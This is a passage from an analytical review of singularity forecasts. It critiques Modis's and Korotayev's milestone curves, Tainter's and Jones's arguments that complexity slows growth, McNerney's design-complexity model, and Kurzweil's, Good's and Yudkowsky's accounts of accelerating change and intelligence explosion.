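| Industrial revolution | 123 | 108 | 130 |
| Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 50 | 62 | 61 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 45 | 42 | 29 |

The S-curve fits better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but its advantage comes mainly from the last gap. The curve's midpoint falls at milestone 27.89, or about 1990.

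Modis's "exponential" is exponential in the number of milestones. In calendar time, it reaches infinity at a finite date, because the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor and so have a finite sum. After the Internet, the gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, about 25 years in all. Counting from 2000, Modis noted that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever happen. He found this absurd and took it as further support for the S-curve. He also argued that complexity breeds more complexity, as rabbits breed rabbits, but that a system with too many links loses its ability to adapt, so complexity must have a ceiling.

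This rules out the infinity, but it does not show that growth will follow the second half of an S-curve, because growth could also settle at a high constant rate. In Modis's forecast, the gaps after the midpoint mirror those before it, lengthening to 69 years, then 124, 245 and eventually 10,800. That symmetry comes from the logistic formula, and data from before the midpoint cannot test it.

Ray Kurzweil used the same milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence for his law of accelerating returns. He plotted the time to the next event and saw acceleration with no end. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) compared the exponential and S-curve forecasts. The exponential implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis had seen none of them. The S-curve implied milestones around 2033 and 2078. He suggested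 that the first might combine advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering with a human mission to Mars, and that the second might be teleportation or the creation of life. Boyer's list had included two undated future milestones, in which humans devastate other species and the environment and then disappear. Modis thought that some scientists would find these more likely than a technological singularity.

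### Panov's list and Korotayev's hyperbolas

At about the same time as Modis, the physicist Alexander Panov in Moscow compiled his own list, with 20 events from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov divided one year by each gap between events to get the number of events per year. This equals Modis's jump in complexity with I set to 1, but Panov treated it as a rate of development.

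Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to both lists:

Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The rate of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left until the singularity date of 2029. This gives one milestone per century in 1829 and one per millennium in AD 29. Each gap between milestones is about half of the time left. Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had called this curve exponential without noticing that it was a hyperbola with a true singularity.

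Both curves account for 99.9% of the variation in their data (R² = 0.999). Korotayev at first doubted the choice and dating of the milestones, but changed his mind because two researchers who shared no sources and did not know of each other's work had produced nearly the same equation. Their lists of milestones are quite different, and only the origin of life has much the same name and date in both.

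However, much of this agreement follows from the method. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) applies the same calculation to the early universe, where milestones became rarer with time, and gets an R² of 0.999996. The paper acknowledges that this "seems too good". If the universe is many times older at each event than at the one before, the gap between the two events is almost the same as the universe's age at the later one, so one divided by the gap gives a hyperbola whatever the events are.

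The lists for life on Earth have the same weakness, except that time is measured back from the singularity instead of forward from the Big Bang. If each milestone is between 1.5 and 10 times closer to the singularity date than the one before, the gap between them is 33% to 90% of the time left at the earlier one. The constant in the formula then lies between 1.1 and 3, a narrow range given that the time left shrinks from billions of years to decades. Almost any list that reaches from the first cells to the Internet would therefore fit a hyperbola well, with a singularity fairly soon after the list ends.

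Korotayev's 2024 paper proposes a better test, numbering the events and checking whether the time left until the singularity shrinks by the same factor at every step. In the paper, that factor is about three for both lists. Panov's own estimate was 2.67, with a singularity in 2004. But even this test is lenient, because the time left falls at every step for any events listed in chronological order.

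### Why the date might mark a slowdown

Korotayev does not expect an explosion around 2027 or 2029, mainly because the world's population followed a hyperbola with nearly the same singularity date until the early 1970s and then began to level off. He places that turning point in 1973 and thinks the pace of major innovations began to slow at about the same time. In his view, the singularity date only roughly indicates when acceleration ends, and the turn comes a few decades before it.

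This argument depends on a connection between milestones and population. Bellina and colleagues deny that a single process produced both curves, because the hyperbolic growth was in the total population but only in the yearly rate of milestones, not their total number.

Korotayev had already made the same distinction in an appendix, but he argues that the two processes are linked. He cites Alexey Fomin, who found that during human history the population grew about 2.8-fold between one milestone and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a similar factor. The rate of milestones would then be proportional to the number of people. One possible reason comes from Kremer's model, in which technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. If each milestone multiplies the level of technology by the same factor, twice as many people reach the next one in half the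 time. This is a good explanation for human history, but it cannot explain why the same curve should fit the three or four billion years before there were any inventors.

The link between population and milestones also weakens the case for a decline in the pace of milestones. Dividing Korotayev's population formula by the one for Panov's list gives one milestone for every 114 billion years of human life. With 8 billion people, that is one every 14 years, and the pace would stay constant once the population stopped growing. For the pace to fall then, people would have to become less inventive on average, or milestones would have to become harder to reach.

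Modis links complexity to a different feature of population, its yearly increase. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the curve for complexity follows that increase with a delay of 23 to 25 years, which he interprets as the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. If he is right, complexity falls towards zero as the population levels off, whereas under Korotayev's link the pace of change would only stop rising. Modis's evidence is that two bell-shaped curves line up when he shifts one of them in time. Many pairs of single-peaked curves would do the same, and he accepts that the match does not prove causation.

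### S-curves inside S-curves

LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, breaks the long acceleration into smaller S-curves and distinguishes three stages: life, humans and civilisation, which began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5 thousand years ago. Early organisms stored information in DNA. Humans also stored it in their minds and passed it on through language, and civilisations wrote it down. Each stage began when the previous way of handling information seemed to be reaching its capacity.

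Each stage contains six steps, and each step is about three times faster than the one before. Six such steps multiply the pace by 729, which roughly matches the thousandfold difference between the stages. Within a step, growth speeds up as a system exploits a new niche and slows down as it approaches the limits of its environment. Further growth then requires a new kind of organisation or source of energy. LePoire thinks the three stages together form the first half of one large S-curve, so three more would follow by symmetry.

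His small-scale example is fundamental physics, where discoveries in each topic followed an S-curve and new topics emerged at first faster and then more slowly. Mechanics and gravitation developed slowly in the time of Galileo and Newton. Progress was fastest in the early to mid-20th century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics. New fundamental discoveries have since become harder and more expensive.

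In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks how close a society can get to its singularity date before it slows down. The title refers to experiments in which physicists moved two halves of a plutonium core as close together as they dared. He suggests that this depends on resources. A world without fossil fuels might have slowed down a step earlier, and one with cheaper energy might manage an extra step. The slowdown would give laws and institutions more time to deal with the side effects of new technology, so he doesn't regard it as a misfortune.

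Smaller S-curves nested within the large one make its midpoint hard to recognise. Modis saw seven of them in his data, although he drew them by eye because there were too few milestones for a proper fit. The latest began with the Renaissance and had nearly levelled off by about 1900, after which milestones came at a fairly constant rate. Every earlier curve had levelled off in the same way before a steeper one began. The 45-year gap that favours the large S-curve over the exponential could therefore be a pause between two small curves.

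### From slower growth to decline

In 2002, Modis forecast that complexity would keep growing, but more slowly. He now forecasts that complexity itself will fall, and the change comes from a new definition. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, and complexity, C, as its capacity to take in information at a given time. This leads to

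C = dS/dt

so complexity is the rate at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the midpoint.

Modis borrows an example from the physicist Sean Carroll and his colleagues. When cream sits on top of black coffee, the cup has low entropy and is easy to describe. When the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its maximum, but the cup is again easy to describe. Partway through the mixing, the swirls make it complex. Modis adds a second example, a die thrown for centuries. As its corners wear down, it gains new ways to land and becomes harder to predict, until it is a sphere that always lands the same way.

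He reuses the bell-shaped curve for human history from his earlier paper but changes what its height measures. In the earlier paper, the height was the amount of complexity that each milestone added, so even a small value meant growth. Now the height is complexity itself, so the downward slope means decline. No new evidence supports this change. If complexity means the number of parts and links in a system, a society that invents less becomes simpler only if it also loses things it already has.

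The analogy with coffee is also loose, because the cup is a closed system that must end up mixed, while a society receives energy from outside and can maintain its order for as long as the supply lasts. Modis replies that the rate of entropy growth also governs systems that are far from equilibrium, but he concedes in the 2026 paper that his equation does not hold rigorously in all cases. Even if it did, it would not determine whether the midpoint is now or a million years away, and the date could come only from the milestones.

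### What AI does to the forecast

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years before Modis had expected the next milestone, in about 2033. The gap after the Internet is therefore 28 years, which is closer to the 38 years implied by the S-curve than to the 13 implied by the exponential. The S-curve clearly did better than the runaway reading, which implied at least five milestones in the time in which Modis counts one. Korotayev's hyperbola, continued past the Internet, would have given milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

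The 28-year gap also counts against the claim that the peak came in 1990. It is the shortest on the list and makes the Internet's jump 0.036, about 60% larger than the one before, so the acceleration had continued by Modis's own measure. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones of human history, from the control of fire to AI. In the 2026 version, the curve's midpoint is at milestone 13.71, roughly 2015, so one new event moved the peak by 25 years. He now expects the next milestone in about 2050, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The fitted curve puts the following milestone about 35 years later.

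AI systems in December 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. If historians decide that the latest systems are a separate milestone, the gap is three years and the jump is 0.33, nine times the Internet's. No S-curve with a peak in about 2015 could fit that. But Modis could also treat all these advances as one milestone, as his earlier list did with the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik, which span nearly two decades. By that precedent, everything that AI achieves until about 2040 could belong to the milestone of 2023, and almost no amount of progress before then would contradict the forecast for 2050.

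Modis advises society to "flatten" the curve by living more simply and consuming less. He thinks people have flourished while complexity was rising and may do worse as it falls, so he wants to postpone the decline. This advice depends on the new definition, because under the old one complexity would still be growing.

### Who decides what counts as a milestone

Modis knew that his choices could bias the result. He turned to outside sources to answer critics of his first list, which he had compiled with colleagues. But eleven of the twelve outside lists did not cover the 20th century, and Sagan's covered it too coarsely. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own, partly to fill that gap. The S-curve differs from the exponential only in the most recent milestones, so the choice between them depends mainly on events that he selected himself.

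For the 2025 update, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The new data consist of Sagan's and Boyer's lists, one that Modis made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and a few suggestions from four scientists, two of them laureates. Neither the scientists' suggestions nor ChatGPT's milestones provide an independent check, because the scientists had already seen the existing list and ChatGPT was trained on texts that include many such lists.

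Another problem is that if the time buckets narrow by a constant factor towards the present and each produces a single milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by roughly the same factor. Modis says he chose the buckets because the dates visibly formed clusters that narrowed in this way. But the dates came from people who had already decided how many events to list for each period.

The choice of events may reflect how people remember the past more than what happened. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2007) lists important events, with each gap between them half as long as the one before. The list starts with modern humans leaving Africa about 40,000 years ago and converges on about 2040. He warns readers not to trust it too much, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the singularity, and may have picked events that fit. He also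 suggests that people and history books give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, perhaps as much to the last decade as to the century before it. Important events would then seem to speed up towards the present in any age, which might explain why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near.

Korotayev would reply that Modis and Panov worked separately and still found the same pattern. That rules out copying, but not a shared bias. Both drew on the standard scientific account of the past, and both followed the single line of descent that leads to humans. Apes and early humans therefore fill much of the last 30 million years in both lists, while neither list includes anything that happened to beetles or grasses in that time. Modis accepts that his universe is "anthropic", seen from the human point of view.

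The memory objection is weaker for early milestones such as the first cells with nuclei, which are known from fossils and rocks, than for events of the last few thousand years. The very end of a list has the opposite bias because, as Schmidhuber remarks, the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge. A list compiled today will probably omit recent events that later generations consider milestones, and a few such omissions are enough to make an accelerating series look as if it had just begun to slow down.

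## The view that complexity slows growth

Modis expects a ceiling partly because a system with too many links loses its ability to adapt. Archaeologists, economists and engineers have described in more detail how complexity might slow further growth. A complex society needs more resources to run, a deep body of knowledge takes longer to learn, and a machine whose parts depend on one another is harder to improve. Each further gain then takes more effort than the last, which could cancel the feedback behind a singularity. Researchers' measures of complexity range from specialised roles and levels of authority to the links between a machine's parts.

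### Cheap solutions first

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) describes societies as problem-solving organisations. When food runs short or an enemy attacks, people create offices, write rules, train specialists and collect more information. These responses often work, but society has to feed and pay the officials, so the cost per person rises with each addition. To show how much complexity has grown, Tainter cites a comparison by the anthropologist Julian Steward. Early anthropologists recorded 3,000 to 6,000 cultural elements among the native peoples of western North America, whereas the American forces that landed at Casablanca in the Second World War brought over 500,000 kinds of artefact.

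People usually try the easiest solutions first and turn to harder ones only when those run out, as Tainter argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006). Later solutions therefore have a lower marginal return, which is the benefit from one more unit of effort. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter and improved feeding and hygiene. The yearly yield per cow rose from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds of milk, but the work per cow rose from 77 to 141 hours. Output per hour fell from 30.8 to 25.4 pounds, and the additional hours produced only about 19 pounds each.

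Tainter also uses the example of English coal, drawing on Richard Wilkinson's history of the period. The population grew rapidly around 1300, around 1600 and in the late 18th century, and people cleared the forests for farmland and fuel. As wood ran short, they turned reluctantly to coal, which was dirtier and more expensive to extract. Coal was also found in fewer places, so they had to build a new system to distribute it. Once miners had used up the shallow seams, they dug deeper, until groundwater flooded the mines and engineers developed the steam engine to pump it out.

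Every step of this story fits Tainter's argument except the last. The steam engine began as an expensive way to deal with the high price of fuel, but it later powered factories and railways, and English output grew much faster than before. Diminishing returns to one method can push people towards a better one, so a process that slows growth in one century can speed it up in the next.

Diminishing returns are also not enough on their own to cause the collapse Tainter describes. Suppose that the benefits of complexity are proportional to its square root, and that a society puts them all into more complexity. Then ε in the basic growth law is −1/2, and complexity grows as the square of time. That is slower than any exponential and rules out a singularity, but growth never stops. For collapse, adding another layer of complexity has to take more resources than it brings in. Tainter thinks this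 happens, and that it leaves a society open to collapse from shocks it would once have survived. He also says that a society can instead deliberately simplify itself or use new sources of energy to support more complexity.

In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011), Tainter rejects the common idea that societies become complex because they have energy to spare. He argues that problems force them to become more complex, which then forces them to find more energy, so conservation alone cannot make a society sustainable. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) turns his theory into a model in which energy passes along a chain of stocks and the size of the bureaucracy represents complexity. The model produces a curve like Tainter's, but in it the returns from exploiting resources fall first, complexity declines as a result, and cutting the bureaucracy does not restore the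 earlier prosperity. If this is right, depletion stops growth rather than complexity, and a society with abundant energy could keep becoming more complex.

### The burden of knowledge

Knowledge is less obviously subject to depletion, because using an idea does not consume it. But the economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, points out that each new researcher is born knowing nothing and must learn what others have discovered before adding to it. As knowledge accumulates, researchers can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them dependent on colleagues. The microprocessor, for example, needed both Ted Hoff, who had the idea, and Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person able to turn it into a working chip.

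Jones found signs of both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999:

- The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors, and teams grew in all 36 fields of technology.
- The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between one patent and the next.

Fields also differ in the way the theory implies. Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields with deeper knowledge, inventors work in larger teams and change fields less often. Drug patents average 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first patent is about 29 in nearly every field. Jones's explanation is that people avoid a field that requires longer study unless it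 pays better, so the length of training evens out across fields, and inventors in deeper fields specialise more instead.

The inventors' ages are the weakest part of the data. Jones obtained them from a public records website that identified only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, who were not a random sample. Teams may also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, though that would not explain why people who work alone change fields less.

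The age at first patent also rises slowly as knowledge accumulates, by 0.66 years per decade. At that rate, it goes from 29 to about 36 in a century, which removes less than a fifth of a career that ends at 65. Growth in the number of researchers can easily make up for that loss. In Jones's model, growth continues, but only because the population keeps growing. The model would explain why productivity growth did not speed up in the 20th century despite an enormous increase in research.

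In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US data on patents per inventor and team size to test whether innovation has become less productive. In *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky conclude that the usual optimism "may be unwarranted". If each patent is divided equally among its inventors, the share per inventor in Jones's figures fell from 0.58 of a patent in 1975 to 0.43 in 1999, a drop of about a quarter.

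However, patents are a poor measure of progress. Tainter's 1988 book had already shown patents per scientist and engineer falling sharply between 1900 and 1954. The economist Fritz Machlup, who supplied those data, suggested that inventing might have become less productive, but that it was also possible that fewer inventions could be patented or that inventors had become less inclined to apply. A team of three may also produce a better invention than one person could.

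### Links between the parts of a design

A machine can be hard to improve even for people who understand it fully, because changing one part disturbs others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how much this slows the fall in costs.

Their simplest case is a machine with one part, whose cost c lies between 0 and 1. At each attempt an engineer draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it if it is lower. The chance of success is c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the average change per attempt is roughly

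dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

After t attempts, the cost is therefore proportional to 1/t. Progress slows because a cheap design is hard to beat by luck.

Now suppose that each change affects d parts at once. The engineer has to redraw all d costs and keeps them only if their total falls. If the total is C, the chance of this is C^d/d!, as long as C is no more than 1. At a total cost of 0.1, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 10 with one part, 1 time in 200 with two linked parts, and 1 time in 240,000 with four. A success still removes a similar fraction of the cost, so

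dc/dt ∝ −c^(d+1)

c ∝ t^(−1/d)

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 84% | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

The full formula replaces d with γd, where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In many industries, costs fall to about 80% of their previous level each time total production doubles, which would make γd about 3. Such figures give only the product of γ and d, so they do not show that links are the cause.

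The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. In the long run, a machine with a thousand parts improves as fast as one with ten, provided that each change disturbs equally few of them. In this model, complexity therefore slows long-run improvement only through the links between parts.

In real designs, some parts have more links than others, and the part that is hardest to change eventually accounts for most of the cost. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, one of seven parts could change only together with three others. As is normal for a design with one bottleneck, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly whenever that part improved.

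McNerney and colleagues take the number of attempts as given. Adding a feedback shows what a singularity would require. Let q = 1/c stand for performance, and suppose that better technology lets people make more attempts, so that attempts per year are proportional to q^m. Then

dq/dt ∝ q^(1 + m − γd)

This is the basic growth law with ε = m − γd, and it blows up only if m is greater than γd. If γd is 3, a singularity requires each doubling of performance to multiply yearly attempts by more than eight. At exactly eight, growth is exponential, and below that it is slower. A singularity is therefore still possible when parts are linked, but only if the feedback is strong.

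Modelling improvement as a series of random attempts probably exaggerates its difficulty. McNerney and colleagues accept that a designer who understands the machine should do better than chance, and that engineers often improve a technology by changing which parts depend on which. They proposed comparing the links in real designs, such as a 13-part car brake system, with the rate at which costs fell, but did not make the comparison. *How much can we influence the rate of innovation* gives some theoretical support from a different model, concluding that the mix of simple and complex products in a field partly determines how fast the field innovates, whatever people do to speed it up.

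### Coordination in organisations

People who work together face a similar problem. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the amount of communication can grow much faster than the group. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson, whose work Tainter cites, argued that groups handle the extra load until they reach their capacity, after which their decisions get worse and they tend to develop a hierarchy.

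In a hierarchy, the share of managers barely rises as the organisation grows. If every manager supervises seven people, 49 workers need eight managers, who make up 14.0% of the organisation. With 117,649 workers, managers still make up only 14.3%. But the number of management levels grows from two to six, so information passes through more people to reach the top. Decisions can therefore become slower even when the share of managers stays constant. A share that rises with size would suggest that managers are needed for work beyond ordinary supervision.

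Evidence from companies is less direct. Coordination costs could explain why larger listed companies earn less per dollar of assets, but these companies may also have used up their best investments.

On governments, Tainter summarises Bernard Lewis's account of the Ottoman Empire. When money had run short in the past, the Ottomans had cut the number of paid soldiers and relied on cavalrymen, whom they rewarded with land. In the 16th and 17th centuries, firearms and artillery required a larger paid army, so the Ottomans could no longer do this. Courtiers and speculators took over the cavalrymen's estates, and private tax collectors kept part of the revenue. The army, palace and bureaucracy became more expensive, while farming was no more productive than in medieval states. But trade routes had also moved away from the region, and an influx of gold from Spanish America had ruined the currency,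 both of which would have hurt an empire with a smaller bureaucracy too.

### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves applied this kind of argument to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in about 2045. They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". They wrote that as scientists study natural systems more deeply, they need ever more specialised knowledge and have to expand their theories "in more and more complex ways" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). Their main example is the brain, whose structure they say "is getting harder" to understand "as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

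AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI requires software as well as faster computers. Writing that software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy one, or a method of building something equivalent from scratch. They thought progress on all three was too slow and irregular to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that the argument contains no measurements, and that without them nobody can tell whether slow progress towards a distant goal will miss a particular date.

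*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves, who had said that laws of accelerating progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that they were confusing one technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but as they approached their limit, engineers put more effort into finding a replacement. He compared the trend to a gas, whose pressure is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not.

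He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome holds the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of them must repeat a limited number of patterns.

The genome argument shows that the brain's design is compact, but a compact design can still be hard to understand. The TAP equation, for example, fits on one line, yet in five steps it turns two items into a number too large to write out. Kurzweil's point about vacuum tubes is stronger, but *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* objects that solving earlier problems does not guarantee that people will solve the next one.

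Developers have since built highly capable AI systems without a detailed theory of the brain, using the third of the routes that Allen and Greaves considered too slow. Understanding the brain may still be as hard as they said, but they were wrong to assume that progress in AI depended on it. An obstacle in one line of research slows a whole technology only if researchers have no way around it.

### Ways around the brake

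Engineers can often remove links between parts, which McNerney and colleagues suggest as a way to speed up improvement. In their formula, if γ is 1 and a redesign reduces the number of parts that each change affects from ten to three, halving the cost requires multiplying the number of attempts by 8 instead of 1,024. Modular design removes links by dividing a machine into units that interact only through a fixed interface, so engineers can replace one unit without changing the others.

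The interface then becomes the hardest part to change, because everything depends on it. This hardly matters while the interface accounts for little of the cost, but in the model it eventually becomes the bottleneck. Modularity can therefore allow a long period of fast progress, but it does not permanently stop complexity from slowing that progress.

A tool that reduces the time or money each attempt takes, such as a faster test rig, moves the technology further along the same curve. A tool that predicts how a change will affect other parts is more valuable. Engineers who have one no longer need to find a good combination by luck, and that can change the curve itself.

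Abstraction reduces how much people need to know, as modularity does in machines. A programmer can use a library without knowing how it works, and a physics student can learn one theory instead of the many separate results it replaced. If such shortcuts kept pace with discovery, the burden of knowledge would not grow. In Jones's data, the age at first patent was still rising in the 1990s, so the shortcuts had not kept pace by then.

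The main reply to Tainter is that new energy sources can keep a complex society going, and he accepts this. Coal eventually supported far more complexity than wood had. But he regards such a recovery as one of three possible outcomes, and his theory does not imply that a new source will arrive in time.

### Telling a brake from a temporary slowdown

Slower progress could come from a war, a cut in funding or a single bottleneck, so the effort needed for a gain of fixed size is more informative than the rate of progress. If progress slowed because people made less effort, the next 10% improvement should take about as much effort as the last one once total effort recovers. If complexity is slowing progress, each 10% improvement takes more effort than the last, even while total effort grows.

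If design complexity causes the slowdown, technologies with more links between components should improve more slowly, and a redesign that removes links should speed up later progress. If the burden of knowledge causes it, a tool or theory that reduces what inventors must learn should lead to younger inventors and smaller teams. If a slowdown ended without such a redesign, tool or theory, that would suggest another cause.

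Over longer periods, declines in returns to effort are temporary if new methods or energy sources repeatedly raise returns above their previous peak. If the recoveries become weaker or arrive further apart, complexity is slowing growth more than new methods and energy sources are speeding it up. The answer can also depend on whether effort is measured in labour or energy. American dairy farmers later mechanised, and their output per hour rose far above the level of 1850, so the decline Tainter recorded was temporary when measured in labour. But Tainter points out that industrial farming in some places uses more energy than it produces, so returns on energy could still be falling.

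## Whether growth of complexity and growth of intelligence are one process

In most of the models described so far, people become more numerous, better connected or better equipped, but no more intelligent. Machines that do research might change that. Some researchers expect such machines to continue the growth of complexity that began with the first cells, while others expect a different process with its own causes. If there is only one process, the history of population, patents and cities is evidence about the future of AI, and whatever slows complex societies should slow AI too. These conclusions don't follow if the two processes are separate.

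Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing better problem-solvers, while complexity still refers to parts, links and levels.

### One feedback from cells to computers

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) makes the best-known case that the two are one process. He argues that evolution uses the most capable methods of each stage to create the next, so its pace increases. DNA gave living things a digital record of what had worked. Humans, who combined reasoning with an opposable thumb, moved the process from biology to technology, and Kurzweil expects it to continue in minds that are partly and then mostly artificial. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

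Kurzweil's law describes the growth of "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose. Order in this sense is closer to intelligence than to complexity. An engineer who makes a machine work better with half the parts has increased its order and reduced its complexity. So the law covers the growth of complexity only if more capable things usually have more parts and links, which is often true but is a separate claim.

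Kurzweil put the law into equations in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge:

V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Together these give dW/dt = c1c2W, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c3 e^(c4 t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

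dW/dt = c1c2c3 e^(c4 t) W

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4) e^(c4 t)]

This is a double exponential, so W is finite at every date.

Sandberg finds it unclear why N should follow a fixed exponential. More knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², which gives hyperbolic growth, and even a much weaker dependence on W would produce a blow-up.

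When Kurzweil states the law in words, he includes this feedback, writing that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more effective. In his equations, however, N depends only on the date. He knew that stronger feedback leads to a singularity and rejected it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched his data. Finite resources rule out infinite knowledge, but they don't justify leaving out the feedback while resources are still plentiful.

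### Brains made of many people

Heylighen also sees one process, but locates it in the media through which people cooperate. People often coordinate without planning to, because the changes one person makes to a shared environment guide the next person. Biologists call this stigmergy. Wasps build nests this way, each adding cells to what others have built, and Wikipedia's contributors work similarly when they correct one another's articles without meeting. A better medium spreads solutions faster, and some of those solutions improve the medium. Institutions reduce the conflicts that come with more contact.

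Heylighen calls the product of this feedback the global brain. He compares the web to the shared workspace where, on one theory of consciousness, specialised parts of a brain pool their results. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, he describes Vernor Vinge's related idea that the intelligence worth measuring is that of a person and a computer working as a team. Vinge thought that a PhD with an advanced workstation should already be able to solve every IQ test ever devised. The one-process view is therefore partly a matter of definition, because if a mind includes its tools, every useful tool makes it more intelligent.

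Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, treat innovation as a property of networks of people, which they call collective brains. In their account, new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of other people's ideas, so the rate of innovation depends heavily on how many people are connected and how faithfully they learn from one another. For example, the small size of the Tasmanians' network is a likelier cause of their loss of bone tools than any change in their brains. But such cases compare networks of similar brains, so they cannot show what would happen if the brains improved.

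In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the argument to AI. In their account, each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thought. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct the whole, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that outlast their members. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with a far larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. They compare the growth of this explosion to that of a city, and think the picture of a single machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

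Part of their evidence comes from AI systems that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning these systems write out often resembles several people questioning and correcting one another. Developers had rewarded the systems only for correct answers, and the argumentative style appeared anyway. Experiments that strengthened this style showed that it contributed to the systems' accuracy on hard problems. This is good evidence that sound reasoning resembles a debate. But the debate took place inside one system, which also suggests that a single mind can provide for itself much of what it would otherwise need from a society.

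### A mind that can redesign minds

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a feedback process in which the designer itself improves. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same.

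Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of technology. His main argument is that human brains have hardly changed throughout recorded progress. People invested the gains from farming, science and computers in more people, better schools and better tools, but could not invest them in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could invest its gains in its own intelligence, by running on more hardware or rewriting its own methods. Yudkowsky therefore expects growth to be much faster once gains can go back into improving the intelligence that produced them.

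He had made the same distinction in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their modest forms, he wrote, accelerating change and an intelligence explosion support each other, since technology helps produce more technology and intelligence is the source of technology. In their strong forms they conflict. Strong accelerating change means that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can extend today's trends to 2099, but in a strong intelligence explosion those trends break as soon as smarter minds exist and speed up research.

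The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex, and no amount of contact among chimpanzees has produced human-level technology. This is hard to reconcile with Evans and colleagues' claim that no earlier intelligence explosion was an upgrade to individual brains. They cite research showing that primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Group life may well have driven brain growth, but that growth was still an upgrade to individual brains. Their claim is much stronger for writing, law and science, which transformed what people could do while brains stayed nearly the same.

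### Whether history can decide

Sandberg thinks that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Fitting a curve to past population or output assumes that the process behind the singularity was already under way, but the feedback Good described begins only when machines can design machines.

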